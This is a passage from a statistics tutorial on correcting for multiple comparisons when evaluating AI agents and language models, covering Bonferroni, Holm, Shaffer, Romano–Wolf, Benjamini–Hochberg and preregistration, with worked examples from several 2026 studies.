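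The exaggeration comes from selecting significant results, so it disappears if the evaluator reports the gap regardless of the p-value. A's 8-point lead is an unbiased estimate if the evaluator would also have published a 3-point lead, but it is probably too high if the evaluator would have published only a significant result. Running both agents on 200 new episodes and reporting the result either way would give an estimate without this bias.

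## Fixing a few comparisons in advance

The example so far has only two agents, but researchers usually compare a new method with several other methods and several cut-down versions of it. Suppose the evaluator runs six agents, A to F, on the same 200 episodes. That makes 15 pairs, and testing every pair at the 5% level gives the evaluator 15 chances to declare a difference where there is none.

A contrast is one specified comparison, such as A minus B. A family is the set of contrasts over which the evaluator wants to limit the chance of any false positive, and the probability of at least one false positive in the family is the family-wise error rate. If all the agents are equally good and the tests are independent, each test avoids a false positive with probability 0.95, and all *m* tests avoid one with probability 0.95^*m*. So

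family-wise error rate = 1 − 0.95^*m*.

| Contrasts tested at 5% | Chance of a false positive, independent tests | Upper bound, any tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 15% |
| 5 | 23% | 25% |
| 15 (all pairs of six models) | 54% | 75% |
| 45 (all pairs of ten models) | 90% | 100% |

The bound in the last column is the number of contrasts times 5%. It works because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. Williams points out that the argument holds even if the tests are not independent.

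### Contrasts that share a model

The tests in a model comparison usually aren't independent. Suppose an evaluator compares five new agents with B. If the 200 episodes happen to be unusually hard for B, all five gaps come out too large. If all six agents are equally good, their scores have the same variance, and every pair of agents has the same correlation, then any two of the five gaps have a correlation of 0.5.

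False positives then tend to occur together, which lowers the chance of getting any. That chance is about 18% for the five contrasts with B, against 23% for independent tests, and about 37% for all 15 pairs of six equal agents, against 54%. But a baseline that happens to score low can make a whole table of improvements look real.

### Why intervals do not remove the problem

Replacing p-values with confidence intervals, as guides often recommend, does not correct for multiple comparisons. An interval excludes zero exactly when its matching test finds a significant difference, so an evaluator who computes 15 unadjusted intervals and highlights the ones that exclude zero makes the same errors as one who runs 15 unadjusted tests.

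The problem remains even if nobody checks whether the intervals contain zero. Among 15 intervals, each with a 5% chance of missing its true gap, the expected number of misses is 0.75, and a reader can't tell from the table which intervals, if any, missed.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, tested whether a language model that checks mathematical solutions raises fewer false alarms when its context already contains an earlier check and repair. On one of their three models, two of the contrasts had 95% intervals of −6.4 to −1.0 points and −6.0 to −0.1 points. Both intervals exclude zero, but neither contrast remained significant after correction over the family of 24 contrasts, and they drew no conclusion from either.

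Testing fewer contrasts reduces the family-wise error rate, and adjusting the remaining ones controls it. The reduction holds only if the evaluator chooses the contrasts before seeing the results. An evaluator who looks at 15 pairs and reports the best three still has the error rate of testing all 15.

### The Bonferroni interval on the example

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% equally among the contrasts. With *m* contrasts, each test uses a threshold of 0.05/*m* and each interval a level of 1 − 0.05/*m*. By the bound above, the family-wise error rate then can't exceed 5%, provided that each test or interval has the error rate it is supposed to have. For A's 8-point lead over B, with a standard error of 3.6 points:

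| Contrasts in the family | Level of each interval | Multiplier | Interval for A − B (points) | Power at 200 episodes | Episodes for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1.96 | 1.0 to 15.0 | 61% | 311 |
| 3 | 98.33% | 2.39 | −0.5 to 16.5 | 44% | 415 |
| 15 | 99.67% | 2.94 | −2.5 to 18.5 | 25% | 565 |

The last two columns assume a true gap of 8 points. An evaluator who prefers p-values can multiply each one by the number of contrasts, so with three contrasts, the exact p-value of 0.036 becomes about 0.11. For a Bonett–Price interval, the evaluator replaces 1.96 with the larger multiplier. For a percentile bootstrap interval with three contrasts, the limits become the 0.83rd and 99.17th percentiles of the resampled gaps.

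The 34-to-18 split supports a lead for A if A − B was the only planned contrast, but not if it was one of three. Testing 15 contrasts instead of one takes only 82% more episodes, because the multiplier rises much more slowly than the number of contrasts. Bonferroni is also only slightly conservative here. For all 15 pairs of six agents, its multiplier is 2.94, while one that takes the correlations into account would be about 2.85.

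The evaluator has to account for this loss of power when choosing the number of episodes. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) did not do so in *Too Late to Prune*, a preregistered experiment that gave 148 three-person teams access to a language model at different stages of a design task. They planned 30 teams per condition, enough for 80% power to detect a difference of 0.74 standard deviations in a single pairwise contrast at the 5% level, but their analysis covered eight contrasts.

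The main contrast had a p-value of 0.018 before correction and 0.048 after the preregistered correction, which limits the share of false positives among the significant results. The stricter Bonferroni correction would have given 0.14. With eight Bonferroni-adjusted contrasts, the true difference would have had to be about 0.94 standard deviations to keep 80% power.

### Bootstrap intervals at 99% and beyond

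An adjusted bootstrap interval depends on the far ends of the histogram, where few resamples fall. Luo (2026), in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, studied Disco103, a reinforcement learning rule that another learning process discovered. The main analysis uses a family of 11 contrasts, so each interval's level is about 99.545%. With 10,000 resamples, about 23 values lie beyond each limit.

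That is about as few as an ordinary 95% interval has with 1,000 resamples. To keep the precision of the unadjusted interval, the evaluator should multiply the number of resamples by the number of contrasts, which gives 110,000 here. Luo used 200,000 resamples for a different family, which had 34 contrasts, leaving about 147 resamples in each tail.

Drawing more bootstrap resamples doesn't make up for a small sample. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) used 98.75% intervals for a family of four contrasts and 99.17% intervals for a family of six, each based on 12 matched groups of agents. They warn that the extreme percentiles have limited resolution with 12 groups and that the adjusted levels don't guarantee the family-wise error rate.

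The two errors that make small-sample bootstrap intervals too narrow also affect the adjusted intervals. If the 12 differences are normally distributed, then by a rough calculation a nominal 98.75% interval misses the true value about 3.6% of the time instead of 1.25%, so four of them could have a family-wise error rate of up to 14%. Multipliers from Student's t-distribution would avoid this.

The shortfall doesn't matter for most of their main results. In each of the six contrasts in their first two families, the difference had the same sign in all 12 groups, which has a probability of 0.0005 if both signs are equally likely.

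### Choosing the contrasts

The evaluator should start from the decisions that depend on the results. Suppose that A is a new agent, B its strongest rival, C the agent that a company now uses, and D a version of A without its memory component. E is another cut-down version and F a smaller, cheaper one. Three contrasts might be enough:

| Contrast | Question | What the answer affects |
|---|---|---|
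| A − B | Does the new agent beat its strongest rival? | The main claim of the paper |
| A − C | Does it beat the agent in use? | Whether the company switches |
| A − D | Does the memory component help? | Whether to keep the component |

The other 12 pairs can still appear in an appendix with ordinary 95% intervals, labelled as descriptive. The evaluator should identify the strongest rival from earlier results, because the agent that scores highest on these 200 episodes may do so by luck.

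Each contrast also needs one primary metric. If the evaluator records success, cost and time for every pair, 15 pairs become 45 contrasts. Mazaheri and Mazaheri likewise counted eight contrasts on three models as a family of 24. They also drew conclusions from three other measures of the checker's behaviour, so they gave each of those measures its own family of nine.

A good contrast changes only the factor being tested. Ezaki and colleagues simulated 16 language-model agents that each had to get one job through two servers before a deadline. One server recovered from a failure while the status report still listed it as down. The researchers wanted to know whether a 69-word description of how the server's capacity could change would help the agents discover the recovery.

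Comparing prompts with and without the description would have mixed the effect of its content with that of a longer prompt. The planned comparison was therefore between the description and a 73-word reminder of rules already in the prompt. The description cut missed deadlines by 29.2 points more than the reminder did in one model (97.5% interval 26.6 to 32.0) and by 36.5 points more in another (32.8 to 40.9).

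Luo's study shows what a poor choice of baseline can do. It compared how well Disco103 and DQN, an older algorithm, recovered when the controls of a simple game were suddenly reversed. DQN stores past experience in a buffer and keeps learning from it, so a large buffer goes on supplying examples from before the change. The scores put random play at 0 and perfect play at 1:

| DQN's buffer | Disco103's lead after the change | Adjusted interval |
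|---|---|---|
| 100,000 steps, the original setting | +0.52 | 0.43 to 0.58 |
| 28,672 steps, to match Disco103 | −0.09 | −0.18 to −0.03 |
| 100,000 steps, emptied at the change | −0.32 | −0.40 to −0.25 |

All three intervals exclude zero after Bonferroni correction for 11 contrasts. If the plan had included only the first contrast, the analysis would have confirmed a large lead for Disco103 however strict the correction, even though most of that lead came from the old data in DQN's buffer. The correction limits false positives from chance, but it doesn't fix a bad baseline.

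Whether a correction is needed also depends on the claim. Claiming that A beats at least one of its five rivals needs a correction, because a false positive in any of the five tests could produce the claim. Claiming that A beats all five does not, because all five tests must be significant, so a false claim requires a false positive in every comparison where A is not better. An equivalence test uses two tests at 5% each without correction for the same reason. Requiring all five results to be significant reduces power, however. If each comparison has 80% power, the chance that all five are significant is between 0 and 80%, and would be 33% if they were independent.

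### Recording the plan

A plan limits errors only if it existed before the results did, so the evaluator needs a dated record. For the example it would list:

- the three contrasts and the question behind each one;
- the primary metric (success rate) and the equivalence margin (2 points);
- what to resample, and how to score crashed or invalid episodes;
- the family and the level (three contrasts, 98.33% intervals);
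- the number of episodes (415);
- the date of the freeze, before either agent runs on any test episode.

Ezaki and colleagues froze a written protocol internally before each stage of data collection, but they state that they did not preregister any of it publicly. Readers therefore have to trust the dates, which they could have checked in a public registry.

In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) tested how much changing a model's harness can improve its score, and kept an unusually detailed record. The harness is everything around a trained model that affects its score, such as the prompts, the token limits and the program that reads the answers. Xu and Chen started with a small language model that its developers had tuned on data about ageing.

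Their first study had 47 primary contrasts in families of 9, 13, 9 and 16, with Bonferroni confidence levels from 99.44% to 99.69%. They froze the plan at 06:53 UTC on 30 September 2026, before any model ran on the test items.

Xu and Chen also disclose that the plan was not blind. A pilot on 700 separate items had already shown the direction of two of the four hypotheses, and after seeing those rates they twice changed the set of primary contrasts for one of them. Because the test items were still unused, these changes don't raise the false positive rate on the test, but success on those two hypotheses was less surprising than the word "preregistered" suggests.

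Sometimes a planned comparison cannot be run, and the evaluator has to decide whether to shrink the family. Six of the 34 contrasts in Luo's second family could not run because the intermediate data they needed were missing. Luo kept the correction for 34, which makes the remaining 28 intervals slightly wider than necessary. Shrinking the family would have been harmless here, but routinely shrinking families afterwards lets evaluators drop the contrasts that disappoint them. Mazaheri and Mazaheri write that "a family chosen afterwards is not a correction", and they wrote their own families into the analysis code before any p-value was visible.

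Xu and Chen's plan required them to store digital fingerprints of the exact prompts before the first run on new data. They failed to do so in their fourth study, reported the deviation, and downgraded all of that study's results to descriptive ones.

### Whether to adjust at all

Some statisticians reject adjustment altogether. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman made the best-known case in his 1990 article "No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons." Andrew Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima argued in 2012 that researchers usually don't have to worry about multiple comparisons if they use a better statistical model.

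Bonferroni guards against the case in which every true difference is zero and chance explains the observed ones. Rothman thought this was a strange default for empirical science, which assumes that nature has regularities to find. Gelman and colleagues, whom Williams quotes with approval, say they rarely believe a null hypothesis is strictly true and so don't worry much about false positives.

Tests can produce errors even when no models are exactly tied. If 15 true gaps are all tiny, each test has a nearly 2.5% chance of significantly favouring the wrong model, and if the tests are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 32%. Tiny gaps are common in machine learning, where researchers often compare a model with a compressed copy or with a version that differs in one setting.

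Rothman's second premise is that every adjustment reduces false positives but misses more real differences, and that scientists shouldn't penalize themselves for following leads that might turn out wrong. He is right about the trade-off, since with 200 episodes and a true gap of 8 points, correcting for 15 contrasts cuts power from 61% to 25%.

Whether to adjust for multiple comparisons depends on how the results will be used. A researcher screening 15 variants for a second round of tests loses little by keeping a weak one, but a false positive does more harm to a company that will replace a working agent. Sander Greenland and James Robins made a similar argument in their 1991 reply to Rothman. They accepted his advice against adjusting when the only aim is to report and interpret data, but not when researchers must reach a set of decisions. For those decisions, they preferred Bayesian adjustments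 to conventional ones.

The split between A and B is 34 to 18 however many other agents the evaluator ran. Critics of adjusting for multiple comparisons therefore find it absurd to widen the interval for A versus B because the evaluator also tested agent C.

The evidence about A and B has not changed, but the way the contrast was chosen for the report may have. If the evaluator would have featured whichever of the 15 pairs looked best, chance would fairly often produce a split as uneven as 34 to 18. If the evaluator planned A − B and would have reported it regardless of the result, the unadjusted interval has its 95% coverage.

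The critics' better point is that no theorem fixes the boundaries of a family. Ezaki and colleagues planned 56 contrasts over all stages of their project and divided them into 13 families, each with its own 5% error rate. The upper bound on the chance of at least one false positive in the whole paper is therefore 65%, although the largest effects would survive a correction for all 56 contrasts. Nobody corrects for every test in a career, and any smaller family is a convention. A sensible convention is to group contrasts that support the same claim or decision.

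**Does a hierarchical model make adjustment unnecessary?** Gelman and colleagues would model the true gaps as draws from a common distribution and estimate its spread from the data. Bonferroni keeps each estimate where it is and widens the interval. A hierarchical model pulls the estimates towards their common average, and pulls harder when the gaps as a group look like noise. In the simplest version, with an average gap of zero,

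adjusted gap = observed gap × τ² / (τ² + SE²),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true gaps.

For the 8-point gap, a τ of 3 points gives an adjusted gap of 3.3 points and an interval from −1.2 to 7.8. A τ of 10 points gives 7.1 points and an interval from 0.5 to 13.7. The first interval includes zero, as the Bonferroni intervals do, but it also excludes a lead of 15 points, which they don't. This is an advantage when τ is well known. But six agents give little information about τ, and if one agent is unusually good, the model will shrink its lead along with the others.

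The benefit comes from the shared distribution, so a Bayesian analysis without one doesn't have it. Williams argues that posterior distributions and a region of practical equivalence make multiple comparisons less of a problem, and the region does help, because a trivial lead no longer counts as a win. But he analyses each pair separately, with a prior that carries almost no information, and leaves a hierarchical model over the learned models to future work. Analysing fifteen pairs this way doesn't adjust any result in light of the others.

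Most papers on a new method have more reason to adjust their intervals than not, because they typically claim that the method wins at least one comparison. An evaluator who plans two or three comparisons with separate purposes, and reports all of them, can reasonably leave the intervals unadjusted. In either case, readers need to know the number of comparisons so they can apply the correction themselves.

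### When the unplanned result is the interesting one

A plan with only three contrasts leaves the other 12 of the 15 pairs without confirmatory status. If the small, cheap agent F turns out to beat A by 9 points, the evaluator can report that only as a lead to follow up, even though it may be the most useful finding in the study.

Xu and Chen's second study had this problem. It used multiple-choice questions about ageing to test prompts that an automated search had found for a 14-billion-parameter language model. The planned comparison was between the model using these prompts and the same model answering directly, without reasoning first. The model scored 34 percentage points higher with the searched prompts.

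An unplanned comparison then showed that they scored 54.0% and 54.5%, compared with 53.9% for always giving the most common answer to each type of question. The planned result was correct, but it gave no reason to think the prompts had made the model better than this baseline.

Xu and Chen responded by planning the missing contrast for a third study, on other models and benchmarks, and freezing the plan before the test. All four confirmatory results went against the pattern, with the searched prompts beating the constant answer by 14 to 20 points on sentences from financial news. The pattern seemed to return on a set of forecasting questions, the case most like the one that had prompted the study. But that set had 977 test questions, 23 short of the minimum they had fixed, so they treated it as exploratory and gave no verdict.

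A follow-up can also weaken an interesting result. Ezaki and colleagues had predicted that showing agents proof that the server had recovered would make more of them use it. With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the share of agents using it fell by 12 points (99.17% interval −25.9 to 0.9). In an unplanned check, missed deadlines rose from 25.0% to 31.8% (95% interval for the increase 1.6 to 12.5 points).

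In a later comparison of five models, Gemini again completed fewer jobs, and the unadjusted interval again excluded zero. The p-value after correction for the ten planned contrasts was 0.31.

New episodes are often easy to collect for software agents, so a second test is usually the best way to follow up a surprising result. With robots or paid human raters, a second test may be too expensive, and planning more contrasts from the start can make sense. Going from three contrasts to all 15 raises the requirement from 415 episodes to 565, or 36%, which may cost less than a second study.

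The evaluator can also divide the 5% unequally, since the bound holds for any split that adds up to 5%. Giving 4% to A − B and sharing the last 1% among the other 14 pairs leaves A − B with a 96% interval, from 0.7 to 15.3 points. Each of the other pairs would need a gap of about 12 points to be significant, if the agents disagree about as often as A and B do. This split can detect a large unexpected gap while barely weakening the main comparison, as long as the evaluator fixes it before seeing any scores.

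## Handling comparisons chosen after seeing the results

Suppose the evaluator runs agents A to F without choosing a comparison in advance, then reports the widest of the 15 gaps. If all six agents were equally good and disagreed about as often as A and B do, the best and worst scores on 200 episodes would still differ by more than 6 points on average. The false positive rate is then 37%, the same as for testing all 15 pairs, but a reader who sees only one comparison and one p-value would assume it is 5%.

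When an evaluator chooses a contrast after seeing the results, its family includes every contrast they would have reported if it had looked large. With 15 pairs of models, recording cost and time as well as success gives 45 contrasts, and looking at four task categories as well as the total gives 225. Scanning a bar chart for the widest gap counts as making every comparison in the chart, even if the evaluator computes only one p-value.

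Some post-hoc contrasts involve more than two agents. For example, the evaluator might notice that A and C, which use the same search tool, beat the average of the other four. Scheffé's method covers every such weighted combination. Its multiplier for six agents is about 3.33, compared with 2.94 for Bonferroni over the 15 pairs, so it is worth using only when the evaluator looked beyond pairs.

Bonferroni is valid for any of these families. The procedures below reject at least as many false null hypotheses, or control a different error. To compare them, suppose the evaluator tests five new agents against B and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.018, 0.030 and 0.400. Four are below 0.05, but only 0.004 is below Bonferroni's threshold of 0.05/5 = 0.01.

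### Holm's step-down procedure

Sture Holm published his procedure in 1979:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/5. If it is no larger, declare that contrast significant.
3. Compare the next with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That contrast and all the later ones are not significant.

Here the p-values 0.004 and 0.011 are below their thresholds of 0.01 and 0.0125, but 0.018 is above 0.0167, so two differences are significant under Holm's method. To get adjusted p-values, the evaluator multiplies the sorted p-values by 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, then raises any result that is smaller than the one before it to match it. This gives 0.020, 0.044, 0.054, 0.060 and 0.400.

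The thresholds can rise without breaking the 5% limit. Suppose three of the five null hypotheses are true. Before its first false rejection, Holm's procedure can have rejected at most the two false hypotheses, so the threshold is still at most 0.05/3. A false rejection therefore requires at least one of the three true hypotheses to have a p-value of 0.05/3 or less, and the chance of that is at most 5%. This holds for any correlation between the tests. Since Holm never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni, there is no reason to use plain Bonferroni on a list of p-values.

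### Shaffer's procedure for all pairs

When the family contains every pair of models, some combinations of true and false null hypotheses are impossible. If A and B differ, then C can't equal both. Juliet Shaffer used this in 1986 to raise Holm's thresholds further. At each step she divides 0.05 by the largest number of null hypotheses that could still all be true.

Four models give six pairs. If one pair differs, at most three of the other five equalities can be true at once, which happens when three models are equal and the fourth is different. Shaffer's divisors are therefore 6, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1, while Holm's are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Suppose the five p-values and a sixth of 0.700 came from all pairs of four models. Holm's procedure would reject only the first hypothesis, because the second p-value, 0.011, is above 0.05/5 = 0.01. Shaffer's procedure would also reject the second, because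 its threshold is 0.05/3 = 0.0167. It would stop at the third p-value, 0.018, which is above the same threshold.

Shaffer's procedure gives no extra power when every contrast shares one baseline, as in the original list, because whether one new agent equals B logically implies nothing about whether another does.

### The max-t bootstrap and Romano–Wolf

Holm and Shaffer allow for the worst possible correlation between the tests. The max-t method estimates the correlation from the data by resampling all the models on the same episodes:

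```
scores = 200 episodes x 6 agents
for each contrast j:
    t[j] = gap[j] / SE[j]

repeat 10,000 times:
    idx = 200 random episode numbers, repeats allowed   # same idx for all agents
    for each contrast j:
        t_star[j] = (gap_star[j] - gap[j]) / SE_star[j]
    store the largest |t_star[j]|

c = 95th percentile of the stored maxima
```

Subtracting the observed gap from each resampled gap centres the resampled gaps at zero, as in an ordinary bootstrap test. The evaluator declares contrast *j* significant if |*t*[*j*]| exceeds *c*. If two contrasts tend to have large values in the same resamples, *c* is smaller than it would be if their large values occurred in different resamples.

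For five contrasts that share a baseline and have pairwise correlations of 0.5, *c* is about 2.51 in a large sample, compared with 2.58 for Bonferroni. The first two p-values in the list correspond to 2.88 and 2.54 standard errors, which both exceed *c*.

Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf's 2005 procedure adds a step-down, which drops the contrasts already found significant and recomputes the maximum over the rest. With three contrasts left, *c* is about 2.35, so the third contrast, at 2.37, is significant. With two left, *c* is 2.21, so the fourth, at 2.17, is not. Romano–Wolf therefore detects three differences and Holm detects two, although the margins in this example are small.

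### Benjamini–Hochberg controls something else

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed in 1995 to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. Their procedure sorts the p-values, compares the one at rank *i* with *i* × 0.05/*m*, finds the last one that passes, and declares it and everything before it significant. On the five p-values it finds four differences:

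| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm | Romano–Wolf (approximate) | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.019 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.027 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.400 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Differences found | | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Benjamini–Hochberg yields more findings because its guarantee is weaker. Suppose a study has 100 independent contrasts, 50 with large real differences and 50 with none. The procedure would typically yield the 50 real differences and one or two false ones. The false discovery rate is about 2.5%, well within the limit, but the chance of at least one false positive is about 73%.

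That is good enough for screening variants before a second test, but not for a paper whose main claim rests on one result from the list. The guarantee covers the list as a whole, and the most interesting entry may be false.

### Simultaneous intervals

Simultaneous 95% intervals all contain their true gaps in 95% of studies. The evaluator gets them by using the same larger multiplier for every contrast. With the max-t multiplier for all 15 pairs, A's 8-point lead over B has an interval from about −2.2 to 18.2 points, slightly narrower than Bonferroni's. The Šidák correction sets each interval's level at 0.95^(1/*m*), while Bonferroni uses 1 − 0.05/*m*. For 15 contrasts, this lowers the multiplier from 2.935 to 2.928, which barely changes the intervals.

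Holm, Shaffer and Romano–Wolf have no equally simple intervals, because the threshold for one contrast depends on the results of the others. In the list above, the second contrast is significant under Holm, but its Bonferroni interval includes zero. To make the intervals and tests agree, an evaluator has to use the same single multiplier for both, which slightly reduces power.

### Many tasks: Friedman and Nemenyi

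When a claim is about methods in general, the tasks are the sample, and their scores may not be on comparable scales. Janez Demšar's 2006 paper on comparing classifiers across datasets made a rank-based procedure standard for this case. Williams explains that Demšar preferred it to analysis of variance because the latter requires strong assumptions.

The evaluator ranks the *k* models on each of *N* tasks, with 1 for the best, and averages each model's ranks. The Friedman test then asks whether the average ranks *R* differ more than chance would explain:

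χ² = 12*N* / (*k*(*k* + 1)) × ( Σ*R*² − *k*(*k* + 1)²/4 ).

If they do, the Nemenyi test declares two models different when their average ranks differ by at least

CD = *q* × √( *k*(*k* + 1) / (6*N*) ),

where *q* is 2.85 for six models at the 5% level.

Suppose the average ranks of A to F on 10 tasks are 1.9, 2.8, 3.3, 3.6, 4.6 and 4.8. The Friedman statistic is 17.1, with a p-value of about 0.004. The critical difference is 2.4 ranks, so A differs from E and F, and the other 13 pairs remain unresolved. With 54 tasks the critical difference would be 1.0.

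Ranks discard the size of each win, so the model with the lower average score can come out ahead, as with Wilcoxon's test. The result for a pair also depends on which other models are included. If A narrowly beats B on a task, adding four near-copies that score between them would raise the difference in their ranks from 1 to 5. With scores on a common scale, such as success rates, resampling the tasks avoids both problems.

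### A set that probably contains the best model

Evaluators often only need to know which models could still be the best. The economists Peter Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason proposed the model confidence set for this in 2011. Williams describes the procedure, which starts with all the models and tests the hypothesis that they perform equally well. If the test rejects that hypothesis, an elimination rule removes one model, usually the one that looks worst, and the test runs again on the rest. The procedure ends when the test no longer rejects the hypothesis for the remaining models.

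With six agents, A to F, the successive tests might give p-values of 0.003, 0.020 and 0.120. The evaluator removes F, then E, and stops with A, B, C and D. The best agent is in that set with about 95% confidence, because the procedure normally removes it only if a test falsely rejects that the remaining models are equally good. This assumes there is enough data for the elimination rule to remove a worse model whenever one remains.

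The four remaining models may not be equally good. A small or noisy test set eliminates few models, and a model with erratic scores can remain mainly because the test can't measure its performance precisely.

### How the corrections perform in simulation

Arawjo compared these corrections on synthetic scores for 3 to 20 models. He measured the family-wise error rate when no models differed, and a strict form of power, the chance that the truly best model differs significantly from every other model. Each cell gives the error rate, then the power.

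| Procedure | Success or failure | Continuous scores | Ratings from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3%, 21.0% | 3.1%, 39.3% | 2.9%, 38.2% |
| Holm | 2.3%, 21.9% | 3.1%, 40.5% | 2.9%, 39.4% |
| Shaffer | 2.3%, 22.8% | 3.1%, 41.6% | 2.9%, 40.5% |
| Max-t | 3.5%, 21.9% | 4.0%, 40.4% | 4.3%, 39.5% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5%, 22.8% | 4.0%, 41.5% | 4.3%, 40.5% |
| Friedman–Nemenyi | 0.0%, 7.8% | 1.9%, 36.4% | 0.6%, 31.9% |
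| Benjamini–Hochberg | 2.5%, 26.0% | 3.5%, 45.5% | 3.2%, 44.4% |

Benjamini–Hochberg appears to control the family-wise error rate only because these error rates come from scenarios with no true differences. Every finding in those scenarios is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. Friedman–Nemenyi does badly on success-or-failure outcomes because most of the ranks are tied.

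Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 or more items and Shaffer for fewer. On small samples from real success-or-failure benchmarks, Romano–Wolf's error rate was 7.8% with 10 items, 4.6% with 15 and 3.1% with 20, and then stayed between 2.5% and 4.3%. Shaffer's never exceeded 3.7%. Romano–Wolf's higher error rates come from very lopsided scores, where a resample may contain so few disagreements that the standard error in the denominator becomes unreliable. He therefore also advises using Shaffer at any sample size if some model has fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures.

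His table gives little reason to switch from Shaffer to Romano–Wolf. Romano–Wolf's error rate comes closer to the permitted 5%, but the two have the same power to within a tenth of a point. Romano–Wolf might still have higher average power on individual pairs, which this measure would miss. Shaffer also adjusts whatever p-values the evaluator already has, such as McNemar's, while Romano–Wolf replaces them with its own. For most comparisons of a few models, Shaffer is simpler and loses little power.

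For simultaneous intervals, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction. With success-or-failure scores and real differences between the models, the max-t intervals all contained their true gaps in only 86% of simulated studies, and in 3% in the worst scenario. His Šidák intervals, built on Bonett–Price intervals, did so in 98%. They were also 2% to 9% narrower than his Bonferroni intervals. The two formulas can't explain that much difference in width, so the two sets of intervals probably differed in some other way as well.

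### What three recent studies did

*PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13 language models by the speed, memory use and energy use of their correct programs. For each measure, it applied Holm's procedure to all 78 pairs of models. To get the p-values, it compared the models' programs one problem at a time, fitted a strength score to each model's wins, and resampled the data 10,000 times. It resampled whole problems because solutions to one problem in different programming languages are related.

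The study calls a model a "tied leader" if no other model beats it significantly. The group of tied leaders is much like a model confidence set. If the family-wise error rate is at most 5%, the group leaves out a truly best model in at most 5% of studies. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was a tied leader on all three measures.

The significance test for the strongest pair is imprecise because Holm's first threshold is 0.05/78 = 0.00064, which corresponds to about six of the 10,000 resamples. One of the two problem sets also has only 10 problems. Rua and colleagues note that this leaves little power, but bootstrap p-values from 10 units also tend to be too small, and Holm's procedure can't correct that.

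Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings*, compared 22 models that turn patents into lists of numbers for searching and sorting. They ranked the models, tested each against its neighbour, and reported uncorrected p-values. They told readers to adjust for the paper's roughly 30 tests, for instance with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0017, and gave 0.0013 as a p-value that would still be significant.

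That p-value is the share of resamples in which the lower-ranked model came out ahead, so it is one-sided. Doubling it gives about 0.0026, which is above the threshold. Choosing to compare neighbours in the ranking does less harm than choosing the pair with the widest gap, because neighbours tend to have similar scores. A reader who wants to correct the results still has to double every p-value before applying the advice.

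Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, corrected the p-values but not the intervals. They tested six language models on French questions that lacked apostrophes or accents or contained typing errors. They compared each model's results at two levels of error with its results on the original questions, using four metrics, and applied Holm's procedure to all 48 contrasts. They labelled the 95% intervals as unadjusted.

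Of the 48 intervals, 25 exclude zero, but only 12 of the adjusted p-values are below 0.05. For example, light errors lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 0.77 points, with an interval from −1.40 to −0.15 and an adjusted p-value of 0.53. Widening that interval to account for all 48 contrasts gives about −1.8 to 0.3, which includes zero.

The interval is correct for a reader who chose that model, error level and metric before seeing the results, but a reader who scans the table for intervals that exclude zero needs the adjusted p-value.

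Testing the cells one by one also makes it easy to miss that all 12 accuracy changes are drops, since only two are significant after correction. The cells share the same questions, so the 12 drops are not independent evidence. Even so, a single planned contrast for the average change over the six models would probably have shown the drop more clearly than any one cell does.

### Reporting the winner's own interval

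A paper can also involve many comparisons that it doesn't report. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of an agent on the same 200 episodes and reports only the best one's success rate, with a 95% interval. If all 20 truly succeed 70% of the time, and their results are as correlated as A's and B's, the best one will score about 74.6% on average. Its ordinary interval will lie entirely above 70% in roughly a quarter of studies, instead of the expected 2.5%.

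Pascal Rink and Werner Brannath treat this as a multiple-comparisons problem in their 2025 paper on confidence bounds after model selection. They compute a lower bound for the selected model with a max-t correction over all the candidates, so the bound is valid however the evaluator chose the model. The method also lets a developer take several promising models to the final test. In their simulations, this led to better models than committing to one beforehand, especially with little data. A Bonferroni correction is cruder but needs only a table of the normal distribution. With 20 versions and an observed 74.6%, it gives a lower limit of about 65%, compared with 68.6% for the ordinary interval.

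Testing on new episodes removes the problem. Ma and colleagues used an automated search to write and improve small programs that shorten texts for a language model. The search scored its candidates on 400 training examples. The researchers then scored the selected programs on 800 test examples that played no part in the selection, so those scores are unbiased.

### Adding episodes until the interval excludes zero

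An evaluator who finds an interval that barely includes zero may run another 40 episodes and test again, but each test is another chance for a false positive. If two agents are equally good and the evaluator tests at the 5% level after every 40 episodes up to 200, the chance of at least one significant result is about 14%. Testing after every 10 episodes raises it to about 25%, and with no limit on the number of episodes it rises towards 100%.

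The reported gap is also too large on average, because the evaluator stops when the gap happens to be high. Stopping does much less damage when the reason is unrelated to the direction of the result. For example, an evaluator can safely stop when money runs out or when the interval narrows to a planned width of 10 points.

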